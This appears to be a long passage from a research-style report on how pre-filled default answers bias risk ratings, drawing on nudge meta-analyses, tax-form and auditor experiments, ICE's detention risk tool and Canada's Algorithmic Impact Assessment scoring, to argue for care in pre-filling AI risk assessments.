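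EHS Today reported that 56% of teams had already faced a negative outcome tied to unverified or incorrect AI output. This result comes closer to showing a cause, because the respondents made the connection themselves and may know of a specific mistake and what it led to. But "negative outcome" could mean anything from an afternoon of rework to a prosecution.

Even if the link were proven, it would apply only partly to risk self-assessments. The survey is about guidance on what the law requires, where a mistake can lead directly to a missed duty and a fine. A model-drafted "low" on an AI risk form can be wrong for years without anyone being fined, so fines are a poor measure of whether such ratings are right. Experiments can test the cause more directly because researchers decide who starts with a pre-filled answer or a blank field.

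## Why do people keep an answer that is already there?

Most experiments on defaults concern people's own affairs, such as pensions and organ donation. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a pension plan that employees joined automatically unless they opted out. Participation rose, and many employees kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination themselves.

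Some countries presume that people consent to organ donation unless they object, while others require them to sign up. Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries of both kinds in 2003. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, put the gap in donor registration at nearly 60 percentage points. The number of actual donors differed much less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), also treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

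Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Compared with having no default, the "donor" default hardly changed what people chose, while the "non-donor" default roughly halved the share of donors. Without the third group, we couldn't tell which default had changed people's choices, so experiments on pre-filled ratings also need a blank form for comparison.

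### Reading the default as advice

People may take a default as advice from whoever set it. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, describe an experiment by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein in which participants chose one of two summaries to read. More people chose Summary B when it was the only one on the desk than when both were there, although they could have asked for Summary A. Those who chose it when it was alone also agreed more strongly that they did so because the experimenter wanted them to. Madrian and Shea suspected that the employees likewise treated the company's default as investment advice.

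A project officer who finds "low" next to "unfair discrimination" may likewise assume that a specialist put it there for a reason. If the officer is right, keeping the answer is sensible. The assumption causes problems when nobody meant the answer as advice, for example because the software copied it from last year's file.

To test this explanation, researchers could tell half the assessors that an expert chose the pre-filled ratings and the other half that a computer chose them at random. Changing a rating would take both groups the same effort, so if the second group kept fewer of the ratings, that would suggest people keep pre-filled answers because they treat them as advice.

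### The effort of changing an answer

In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, people could change the default with one click, so physical effort explains little of that result. But thinking also takes effort. An assessor can justify keeping "low" by finding a few facts that fit it. To change it, the assessor has to compare this year's facts with last year's, decide between "medium" and "high", and write a new explanation. Bonner and Majors note that choosing between two similar ratings, such as 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, is particularly tiring. People who expect that work may avoid considering a change.

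Some of the best evidence that people keep defaults to avoid effort comes from a field experiment on retirement savings in Afghanistan by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani. According to Bonner and Majors, the experiment's design ruled out the explanation that people treat the default as advice. Employees kept the default less often when they had a detailed consultation with a financial adviser, and they switched most when the adviser helped with difficult calculations. Monthly telephone surveys about their finances and the savings plan made no difference. This suggests that employees needed help working out whether to switch more than they needed a reminder that they could.

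The work of correcting them was also why DeepDelver's company kept Delve's inaccurate policies.

If effort matters on a risk form, assessors should keep fewer pre-filled ratings when changing one takes less extra work. To test this, researchers could drop the written explanation for changed ratings, or require an equally long one for ratings that stay the same. They could also put the risks in a different order for each assessor and check whether people keep more answers towards the end. The order test would be harder to interpret, because tired assessors might also rely more on the pre-filled answers as advice.

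### Regretting a wrong change

People tend to regret a mistake more if they caused it by acting than if they let it happen. Suppose an officer raises last year's "low" rating to "medium", so the team has to fill in eight more sections, and the system turns out to be harmless. The officer clearly caused that extra work. If the officer instead keeps a "low" that turns out to be wrong, last year's assessor made the same mistake and can share the blame.

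But regret could also lead an officer to change the answer. An officer who imagines a person losing a benefit because of a faulty system may worry more about having left "low" in place than about annoying the project team. Whether regret favors keeping or changing the answer depends on which mistake the officer expects to hear about.

The evidence that people keep a default to avoid regret is weaker than the evidence that they keep it to save effort. Bonner and Majors cite an experiment by Shevchenko and colleagues in which the default for some participants was to continue the same task, and for others to move to a new one. Both groups tended to stick with their default. Bonner and Majors take this as a sign that people like not having to act, but saving effort would also explain it. In their own study of auditors, measures related to advice and effort affected the results, but measures of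 regret did not, possibly because the questions measured regret poorly.

A form could separate the effects of regret and effort by making assessors click "keep" or "change" for every rating, so that keeping an answer is also an action. If assessors then kept fewer answers even though both buttons took one click, regret would be a plausible cause, though the extra click might also have made them stop and think.

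### Staying close to the given number

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a person's estimate to be close to a number they have just seen. Suppose last year's form gave the chance of a privacy breach as 2%. This year's assessor thinks that is too low and enters 5%, but would have entered 15% on a blank form. The assessor has changed the answer, so it doesn't count towards the keep rate, but the old number has still lowered the estimate.

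The same thing could happen on a form with only three levels if an assessor raises a pre-filled "low" only to "medium" when the facts support "high". Researchers who count only unchanged answers would miss this. They need to compare the changed answers with those from a blank form.

Someone who respects last year's assessor might also settle on a number between last year's rating and their own estimate, so a small change doesn't prove anchoring. A better test would show assessors a number that plainly has nothing to do with their system. If their estimates still moved towards it, they couldn't be treating it as advice. Researchers could also show last year's rating beside an empty field. Assessors would then have to enter a rating themselves, but the old one could still anchor them. Requiring assessors to enter a rating may therefore help less than expected if the old one is still on the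 screen.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers usually measure these effects in standard deviations, which lets them compare studies with different outcomes. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option without a default, an effect of that size means about 77% choose it when it is the default. A summary from Columbia Business School, where several of the researchers worked, also puts the average difference at 27 percent.

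White (2021) points out in *The Limits of Defaults* that many of the 58 studies behind the average found no effect or the opposite one, and that chance explains almost none of the variation between them. Decision time may explain some of this variation. In the paper's experiments, defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer.

Mertens and colleagues studied *nudges*, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Across more than 200 studies, the average effect size of nudges was 0.45 in the version first published and 0.43 in the version that later papers cite. The average for defaults was 0.62, close to the earlier result, though the two analyses probably share some studies. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

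### Does publication bias explain the effect?

These averages may be too high because of *publication bias*, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. Small studies give noisy results, so if journals prefer clear successes, a small study will be published mainly when chance has made its effect look large. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this in their data, where less precise studies tended to report bigger effects.

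Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines two types of correction. One estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others, and gives extra weight to those less likely to be published. The other uses the relationship between studies' precision and their effect sizes to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The method runs several versions of both and relies most on those that fit the data best.

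The correction greatly reduced the averages, given here in standard deviations:

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using one result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

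Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults, which they group under "structure" with other nudges such as changes to the range of options. The evidence for this group was inconclusive, with plausible effect sizes from 0.00 to 0.43. If half of people would choose an option anyway, a structural nudge could raise that share to anywhere up to 69%, or leave it unchanged. The title's "no evidence for nudging" is therefore too strong as a description of defaults.

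Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08 for all nudges. They warned against expecting large and consistent effects but made an exception for defaults, which they based on Jachimowicz and colleagues' analysis of 58 default studies rather than on a corrected figure of their own. Both papers share an author with the organ donation study. Goldstein co-wrote the Szaszi paper, and Johnson co-wrote the Jachimowicz analysis.

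Other critics object to averaging such different studies. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) point out that the largest effect among the food nudges came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, after which customers ate more pasta. That result doesn't help predict what a new menu layout would do. The correction also implies that every financial nudge has zero effect, which they find implausible because one of those nudges is a default for car insurance. They think researchers may even publish too few studies of defaults because the effect is so obvious. In their reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation between studies is an important issue.

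Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) questioned the corrections' assumption that true effects spread evenly on both sides of the average. If the average is near zero, about as many nudges should backfire as succeed, yet 91% of the results in the data are positive. Under that assumption, many negative results must never have appeared. But the data would also be consistent with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot.

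Replication Index used a method that avoids this assumption and estimated an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.60. This suggests that some nudges work. But the estimate leaves out the nudges that backfired, so an organisation can't use it to predict the effect of a nudge it hasn't tried.

Newer analyses still find average effects near zero. In *Signal vs. Noise*, Stehlík (2025) summarises one that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies. After correction, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but most of the existing meta-analyses were of low quality. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate-related behaviour in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

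Defaults seem to work better than other nudges. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* describes an analysis of 78 attempts to reduce meat consumption in places that serve food, in which only the 12 that changed the default worked. Twelve is a small number, and publication bias could affect those studies too. Still, the gap in donor registration doesn't depend on small experiments, and it makes an average effect of zero for defaults hard to believe. The original 0.68 is probably too high, but nobody in this dispute has established by how much.

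### From choices to judgments

A pre-filled "low" doesn't change how dangerous the AI system is, whereas a pension default decides which fund an employee gets. An employee who doesn't care which fund that is can keep the default without making a mistake, but an assessor who keeps a wrong "low" has misreported the system's risk.

Researchers therefore need to know the correct ratings and measure how often assessors keep correct defaults and how often they keep incorrect ones, not just how many people keep the default overall. They can't get either rate from the average effect in pension or food studies.

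A default could also change the answer on the form without changing what the assessor believes. Someone who is short of time may leave "low" in place while privately thinking "medium". A default is more likely to change the belief if the assessor treats it as advice or anchors on it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking assessors to rate the same risk again in private after they submit the form. The project gets the same approval either way, but an assessor who privately thinks the risk is higher may watch for problems after the system goes live.

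Pre-filled answers probably have a weaker effect on risk forms than on pension choices. Assessors may know the subject well, they have a duty to answer correctly, and facts in the project file may contradict the pre-filled rating. An employee choosing a pension fund may have no strong view.

But expertise doesn't always protect people from the influence of defaults. Joe and colleagues mention research in which defaults strongly affected whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. The doctors may have had little reason to resist, since a generic drug usually works as well as the branded one. Experts should be more likely to resist a risk rating that is plainly wrong, but many assessors aren't experts, including some of the project officers who fill in the Australian form.

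Even assessors who feel a duty to answer carefully may keep a pre-filled answer. Bonner and Majors cite research in which general instructions to think carefully did not reduce default effects. Assessors may also never find out whether their risk rating was right. If a harm has a 5% chance of happening each year, a wrong rating of "rare" will usually go unnoticed for years.

Other features of a risk form could strengthen the effect. The default often comes from the assessor's own employer, whose apparent advice is harder to ignore than a stranger's. Assessors also fill in forms at work, often with a deadline, and the experiments on decision time suggest that haste makes defaults more powerful. However, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that nudges work about equally well whether people decide automatically or deliberately, and that their effect depends on whether people already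 wanted the option. A project officer who wants quick approval already wants "low", while a specialist from another department may not care.

Risk forms also contain many similar questions in a row, which is boring. A new employee chooses a pension fund once, but the Australian officer has eight risks to rate and may find that the first few pre-filled answers are fine, then be tempted to assume the rest are too. If the officer checks three risks carefully and skims the other five, the only one that should have been "medium" may stay "low".

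## When do defaults lower risk ratings, and when do they raise them?

A pre-filled answer can raise ratings as well as lower them. The direction depends on how the default compares with what people would have written on a blank form, and the size depends on how often they keep it. Let *r* be the correct rating, *d* the default, *k* the keep rate and *b* the average error that assessors make when they write their own answer. Then:

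average error = *k*(*d* − *r*) + (1 − *k*)*b*

The first part is the error in the answers people keep, which is the difference between the default and the correct rating. The second part is the error in the answers they change, which is the error people usually make when they choose a rating themselves.

Here is an example with invented numbers. On a five-point scale, the correct ratings for a set of risks average 3.2. The form pre-fills 2 for every risk, and assessors keep 40% of these answers and replace the rest with their own ratings, which are right on average. The average error is 0.4 × (2 − 3.2) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.48, so the ratings on the completed forms average 2.72.

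The effect of pre-filling is the error on the pre-filled form minus *b*, the error the same people would have made on a blank form. This equals *k*(*d* − (*r* + *b*)), where *r* + *b* is the average rating they would have given without a default. A default therefore lowers ratings if it is below that average, whether or not it is below the correct rating.

So a default that is too low can still help. Suppose the assessors are inexperienced, like some of those in the Australian pilot, and would give the same risks an average rating of 2.6 on a blank form. If the form pre-fills 3 and they keep that answer 40% of the time, the average rises to 2.76, which is closer to 3.2 but still below it.

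The formula assumes that people who change an answer ignore the old one. If they anchor on it, the error grows. In the first example, if assessors who changed the answer moved only three quarters of the way from 2 to the correct rating, their ratings would be 0.3 too low, and the average error would be −0.66 instead of −0.48.

### Defaults that are right on average

The formula also applies the same keep rate to every default. But an assessor who wants a project approved has more reason to question a default of "high" than one of "low", which can bias ratings downward even if the defaults are right on average.

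Suppose a team pre-fills an assessment with last year's ratings. Since then, half the risks have risen by one point and half have fallen by one point, so last year's average is still correct. The team keeps 50% of the ratings that are now too low but only 20% of those that are now too high, and corrects the rest perfectly. The ratings that should have gone up are then 0.5 points too low on average, and those that should have come down are 0.2 points too high, so the overall average is (0.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.15 points too low.

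If the assessors had kept 35% of both the too-low and the too-high defaults, the average error would have been zero, but just as many ratings would have been wrong. The bias could also be upward if assessors expect more blame for rating a risk too low than too high.

### How four answers can change a system's level in Canada

A small bias matters most when a form turns a score into a category. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The software calculates the rating using the method described on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

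The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, which make up the raw score. Another 41 questions, about consultations and safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. If a team gets at least 80% of those 77 points, the software deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting percentage determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
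| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

The level affects what kind of peer review a system needs and how much humans must be involved in its decisions. Level I requires little. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include one system that helps staff process claims. It scored 30 on an older version of the questionnaire, and the requirements listed for peer review, gender-based analysis and notice are all "None".

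Many of the risk questions ask the assessor to rate impact as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high", according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Suppose, for simplicity, that each step is worth one point. A system that should score 88 points, or 52%, belongs in Level III. Its team copies the answers from an earlier form, and ten of them are now one step too low. If the team corrects six and keeps four, the system scores 84 points, or 49.7%, and drops to Level II.

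Those four answers lower the average by only 0.06 points per question, too little to notice by comparing averages. The same mistakes wouldn't change the level of a system that should score 60 points, because it would be in Level II anyway. The harm from a small bias therefore depends on how many systems are close to a boundary.

The deduction for safeguards creates another boundary. To qualify, a team needs at least 80% of the 77 safeguard points, which means 62 points. A system with 95 risk points and 61 safeguard points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. One more safeguard point would lower its score to 48% and move it to Level II.

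On the safeguard questions, a default that is too *high* makes the system look less risky. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and some questions change. The first time, the team answers whether it will consult certain groups, and the second time whether it has done so. If someone copies the first "yes" into the second form, the form records a consultation that may never have happened, and that could be enough for the deduction.

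The instructions also require a team that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the lowest-scoring option, whereas an Australian officer in doubt must choose the higher rating. This default means a Canadian team can get a lower score by investigating less, though the second assessment may correct this if the team has learned more by then. Two questions about the training data let assessors choose "Unsure" and explain why, which at least records what they didn't know.

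Copying an old score would be worse than copying old answers, because the scale has changed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat previously set the maximum raw score at 126 points, so a score of 64 was 51%, or Level III. The maximum is now 169, so the same score is 38%, or Level II. The team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

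### Do people correct only the errors that cost them money?

Tax returns are a good way to test whether people keep low defaults more often than high ones, because some governments pre-fill them and an error can either lower or raise the signer's tax bill.

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017), in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance*, had 554 British taxpayers file a return for a fictitious person. Participants saw that person's true income and expenses. They were paid the income minus 40% tax and any fines, and they knew the chance of an audit was at most 10%, so cheating paid off on average.

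One group got a blank form. For the others, the form already gave an income from self-employment. It was either correct, too low because it left out one of two jobs, or too high because it counted one job twice. Three further groups got the figure that was too low along with a feature that might affect whether they changed it. The average taxable amounts they declared, in the experiment's own currency, were:

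| Form | Average declared | Compared with blank form |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 58,629 | |
| Correct default | 61,936 | +6% |
| Default too high | 67,711 | +15% |
| Default too low | 49,456 | −16% |
| Too low, with a lock | 44,547 | −24% |
| Too low, with a permanent message | 52,190 | −11% |
| Too low, with a message after a low entry | 55,660 | −5% |

The high and low defaults moved the average by almost the same amount. About a third of each group kept the default: 28 people kept the high figure and overpaid, although this cost each of them roughly £5, and 27 kept the low figure and underpaid. This experiment therefore doesn't support a gap as large as the one between the invented figures of 50% and 20% above.

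But of the 43 participants who underpaid with the low default, only 15 simply left it unchanged and were otherwise honest. The rest cheated in other fields as well, or changed the figure and still declared too little. Fonseca and Grimshaw suggest that some people took the error as a sign of incompetence and saw a chance to evade more. Similarly, an assessor whose pre-filled form omits a new data source could guess that the reviewers don't know about it.

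When the form was pre-filled with the correct income, 99% of participants reported the right income, compared with 75% on the blank form. The share whose whole return was correct rose only from about 68% to 73%, which could be chance. Pre-filling didn't save time on average, though the few participants who accepted a wrong default were quick.

The lock required participants to tick a box before they could edit the low figure, and to tick it again to confirm their change. This reduced compliance. About 30% of people with the lock filed a correct return, compared with about 46% of those who had the same default without it, as calculated from the regression results. Audit software that locks answers, or AI risk forms that require extra steps to override an answer, could have the same effect when the default is wrong.

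Fonseca and Grimshaw showed people a message saying that most taxpayers in their position declared more than 40,000 and that lower amounts were more likely to be audited. The message worked best when it appeared only after someone had entered less than that. People then declared more, but the share of fully honest returns didn't rise significantly. The same method would be harder to use on a risk form because nobody knows in advance what rating a new AI system should get, whereas Fonseca and Grimshaw knew the true income and could choose a suitable number.

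Another experiment does suggest that people correct errors selectively. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, participants complied most when the pre-filled figures were correct, less when the return was blank, less still when the figures were too high, and least when they were too low. Some participants also had to confirm that each figure was accurate. This improved compliance only when the figures were too high, where leaving the error uncorrected would have cost the participant money.

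This result implies that getting assessors to look more closely can make risk ratings more accurate but also bias them downward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the wrong defaults are a point too high and half are a point too low. Inattentive assessors keep 40% of each, so their errors cancel out. A confirmation box then makes them look more closely, and they keep only 20% of the high defaults but still 40% of the low ones. The share of wrong ratings falls from 40% to 30%, but the average error goes from zero to −0.1.

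*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) describes two online experiments with American tax returns, which showed that pre-filled returns can reduce compliance compared with returns people complete themselves. The results suggest that people leave errors that benefit them partly because leaving a false figure in place may feel less dishonest than typing it in. Similarly, a project officer who would never write "low" next to a serious risk might leave it there if somebody else had written it.

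Pre-filling some items can also affect the ones left blank. Fonseca and Grimshaw describe data from Finland, where people who received a pre-filled tax return were more likely to claim the deductions already on it and less likely to report others. On a risk form with an open list, assessors might accept the listed risks and add fewer of their own. The average rating of the listed risks could then be accurate even if the most serious risk is missing from the form.

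A Dutch case shows what can happen when a default is high and changing it takes work. In 2022 the tax office sent estimated bills to about 79,000 people who hadn't filed a return after two reminders. According to DutchNews' *Tax office criticised for overestimating income for late payers*, 14,000 of them then filed one, and inspectors found that the office had overestimated the income of 90% of this group. Their average estimated bill was €12,609, more than three times what it should have been.

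These numbers don't show that 90% of all the estimates were too high, because people with an inflated bill had the most reason to file. Someone whose bill was too low could save money by not filing. But some of the other 65,000 people may also have paid too much, for instance because they couldn't cope with the paperwork, so a high default doesn't guarantee that everyone it harms will object.

In all these studies, unlike in risk assessment, there is a correct amount that someone can look up. Even so, *Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the US government could accurately pre-fill only 42% to 48% of returns from the previous year's return and the information it receives from employers, banks and others. An AI risk form relies more on judgment, so its defaults may well be wrong more often. Assessors can also find it easier to justify the answer they want,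 because they can call a risk "unlikely" without misreporting a known amount, as a taxpayer would have to.

### A detention program that stopped recommending release

People don't always prefer low ratings. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain immigrants during their deportation cases. It uses police and immigration records and an interview to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high.

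Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, explain that the program could originally recommend detention, detention with the option of release on bond (a payment that the person loses by not turning up), release without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. An officer then has to agree or give reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

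ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. The Department of Homeland Security said it made the second change to match an executive order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). News stories described the program as always recommending detention, which was nearly accurate, but it could still refer cases to a supervisor.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the second change. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode "detain" recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the program now made them in more than 90% of cases. When officers decided to release someone, supervisors overruled them more often.

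Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode "release" recommendations well over half the time and "detain" recommendations almost never. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) found that officers also disagreed more with low risk ratings than with high ones in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. One explanation they give is fear of a public outcry if a released person commits a crime, a risk officers don't face when they detain a harmless person.

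A project officer who wants quick approval has a reason to question high-risk answers more than low-risk ones, and an officer with the opposite incentive has a reason to do the reverse. We therefore can't predict the bias from the default alone.

Figures from New York show why it's hard to blame the software for everything that happened. They come from Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement for a lawsuit, and cover people whom the program rated as low-risk for both danger and absconding:

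| Year | People | Program recommended release | ICE released or offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 36 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 3 | 96% |

Hausman told the court that the change in the program's recommendations caused the change in final decisions. But detention had already become much more common in 2015, when the program still recommended release for most of these people. In 2017 it recommended release 148 times, all before the June change, and ICE released or offered bond to only 36 low-risk people all year, so officials must have rejected at least 112 of the 148 recommendations, or 76%. Koulish and Evans also found that officers began to disagree with the program in February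 2017, four months before ICE changed it.

The 2018 figures are even harder to explain as a default effect. The program recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the decision on the other 144 to a supervisor, but ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond. In most of these cases, the program had not recommended detention, so supervisors had no such default to accept. The agency's policy is a better explanation, and supervisors would probably have followed it even if the form had been blank.

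Hausman's national estimate is stronger evidence than the New York figures, because a gradual change in attitudes wouldn't suddenly halve releases. But when ICE changed the program's recommendations in June 2017, the program also began to refer far fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman couldn't separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the scores for absconding. Officers may also have understood the change as an order. The default effect may therefore account for only part of the drop in releases that followed ICE's stricter policy.

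Officials have continued to follow the recommendation to detain in most cases. A June 2024 inspector general's audit, reported by HSToday, found that over two years ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people for whom the program recommended detention, which means it kept about 97% of them detained. This is partly because the law requires detention for certain groups whatever their risk. Such rules can matter more than any risk rating. Villagran (2026) reported in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the administration's broader "mandatory detention" policy.

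Koulish and Calvo also found that managers edited the program repeatedly, partly to reduce disagreement from officers and supervisors. The program had 19 versions between 2012 and 2016. A high keep rate can therefore mean either that people follow the default or that managers have moved it towards what people already wanted. The same thing could happen in a company whose project teams repeatedly change "medium" to "low". If the compliance department treats these overrides as complaints and changes the default to "low", the keep rate will rise because the default now matches the rating teams were already choosing.

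## What happens when auditors start from last year's ratings or a standard list?

Auditors often rate risks on forms that already contain last year's answers, so experiments on auditors are the closest match to an officer reopening an old AI assessment. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018), in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments*, tested whether pre-filled answers make the ratings less accurate. Of the auditors they sampled, 22% had used only pre-filled forms, 28% had used only blank ones, and the rest had used both.

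The American audit regulator complained that auditors sometimes leave a rating unchanged when the risk has risen, which can lead them to do too few checks and miss an error in the accounts. Partners at audit firms told Bonner and colleagues that auditors also fail to lower ratings when they should, and then spend hours on unnecessary checks.

In the experiment, auditors with pre-filled forms were less accurate on risks that had changed, because they kept last year's ratings more often and worked fast. A stronger preference for accuracy reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Bonner and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors who kept old ratings were looking for reasons to support an answer they already favoured, and that those who worked fast were reading the facts superficially.

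### The same task in 2025

Bonner and Majors repeated the task with 111 junior auditors from several firms, who averaged about 14 months' experience. Each auditor read about a client's current circumstances, rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and wrote down the evidence for each rating. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same.

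About half the auditors got a form pre-filled with last year's ratings and evidence, while the others got blank fields. Everyone could open last year's form in a separate file, so both groups might have anchored on the old ratings. The experiment therefore measures the effect of pre-filling the old answers, not the effect of knowing about them.

About half of each group also received an extra instruction about getting the direction of change right. The average numbers of correct ratings were:

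| Form | Extra instruction | Correct on the 14 changed risks | Correct on the 5 unchanged risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Pre-filled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with blank forms moved 70% of the changed ratings in the right direction, compared with 53% for auditors with pre-filled forms. The difference of 2.43 ratings is too large for chance to explain, although the published figures imply a plausible range of about 1.0 to 3.9.

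Training and a duty to be accurate evidently did little to reduce the effect on these auditors. The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, more than the uncorrected average of 0.68 for defaults in general. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because a total over 14 ratings is less noisy than a single choice, which makes the effect look larger in standard deviations.

Still, most auditors with pre-filled forms reviewed the old ratings. As a group, they kept 91% of the ratings that were still right and at most 47% of those that were now wrong. They also varied more than the auditors with blank forms, with a standard deviation of 3.56 ratings compared with 2.07. Some probably did as well as anyone with a blank form, while others left most of the old ratings unchanged.

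### When pre-filling gives more correct answers

Pre-filling helped on the risks that had not changed. Auditors with blank forms changed 37% of the ratings that should have stayed the same, perhaps because one auditor would rate a risk 3 where another would rate it 4, or because they felt they should give new answers on a new form.

Across all 19 risks, the pre-filled group rated about 12 correctly and the blank group about 13. But 14 of the risks had changed, which is a lot for one year. If the share of changed risks didn't affect how accurately auditors rated either changed or unchanged ones, pre-filled forms would give more correct ratings whenever fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed. An organisation whose AI systems barely change between reviews could therefore make fewer errors by starting from last year's answers.

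This comparison is rough because Bonner and Majors scored the two kinds of risk by different standards. When a rating should have changed, they counted any move in the right direction as correct, even one step when the facts called for three, but when it should have stayed the same, the number had to match exactly. Counting partial moves as correct also hides anchoring.

A rating that wrongly stays the same is also harder to catch than one that wrongly changes. When a rating changes, a reviewer can see the difference from last year and read the reason. Bonner and Majors point out that inspectors might have to redo most of a risk assessment to find a missed change, and that they don't have time to do so.

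Audit firms like pre-filled forms partly because they make work more consistent. Bonner and Majors suggest that, with the extra instruction, the partner in charge of each audit could choose the format and might prefer pre-filled forms for clients whose risks seldom change. But the partner would have to guess beforehand what the assessment is meant to determine.

AI assessments may reuse old ratings at a worse time than audits do. Australian officers have to reopen the old form when a system changes materially, and that change may have just made several of the ratings wrong. The auditors with pre-filled forms did worst on ratings that had become wrong.

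### Less accurate, but not necessarily too low

These results show a loss of accuracy, but they don't show a downward bias. The main measure combines risks that had risen, for which an old rating is too low, with risks that had fallen, for which it is too high.

If every error on the pre-filled form was an old rating left in place, and auditors missed 47% of both the rises and the falls, they would have left 3.8 ratings too low and 2.8 too high. The form would then slightly understate risk overall, but only because the researchers had made more risks rise than fall.

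Carried-forward ratings therefore lag behind changes in the actual risk, so they can be too low or too high. They will probably understate the risk of an AI tool that has spread from 20 volunteers to a whole department, and may overstate the risk of one whose developers have spent the year fixing its faults.

The auditors also had reasons to err in either direction, because raising a rating meant more work and lowering one might mean missing an error in the accounts. Unlike many project officers, they had no project of their own to get approved.

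### An instruction that helped

Bonner and colleagues had already tried two reminders in 2018. One warned auditors to stay sceptical and not to rely only on what they knew from previous audits, and the other added an example from the task. Neither reduced the harm from pre-filling.

The 2025 instruction was more specific. It told participants that their firm's leaders wanted them to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct" and not to worry about the exact number. It also explained that direction matters because correctly raising a rating makes the team more likely to find serious errors, and correctly lowering one saves hours.

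With this instruction, the pre-filled group's score on changed risks rose from 7.39 to 9.26, close to the 9.82 scored by auditors with blank forms and no instruction. The group's score on unchanged risks stayed about the same, so the auditors weren't changing ratings just for the sake of it. Auditors with blank forms also did better on unchanged risks when given the instruction, perhaps because it mentioned "not changed" as a possible answer.

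Bonner and Majors' data can't support their conclusion that the instruction fully removed the harm from pre-filling. Among auditors who got the instruction, those with pre-filled forms still scored 0.85 lower on changed risks. That gap could be due to chance, but its plausible range is −0.6 to 2.3, so most of the original gap of 2.43 might remain.

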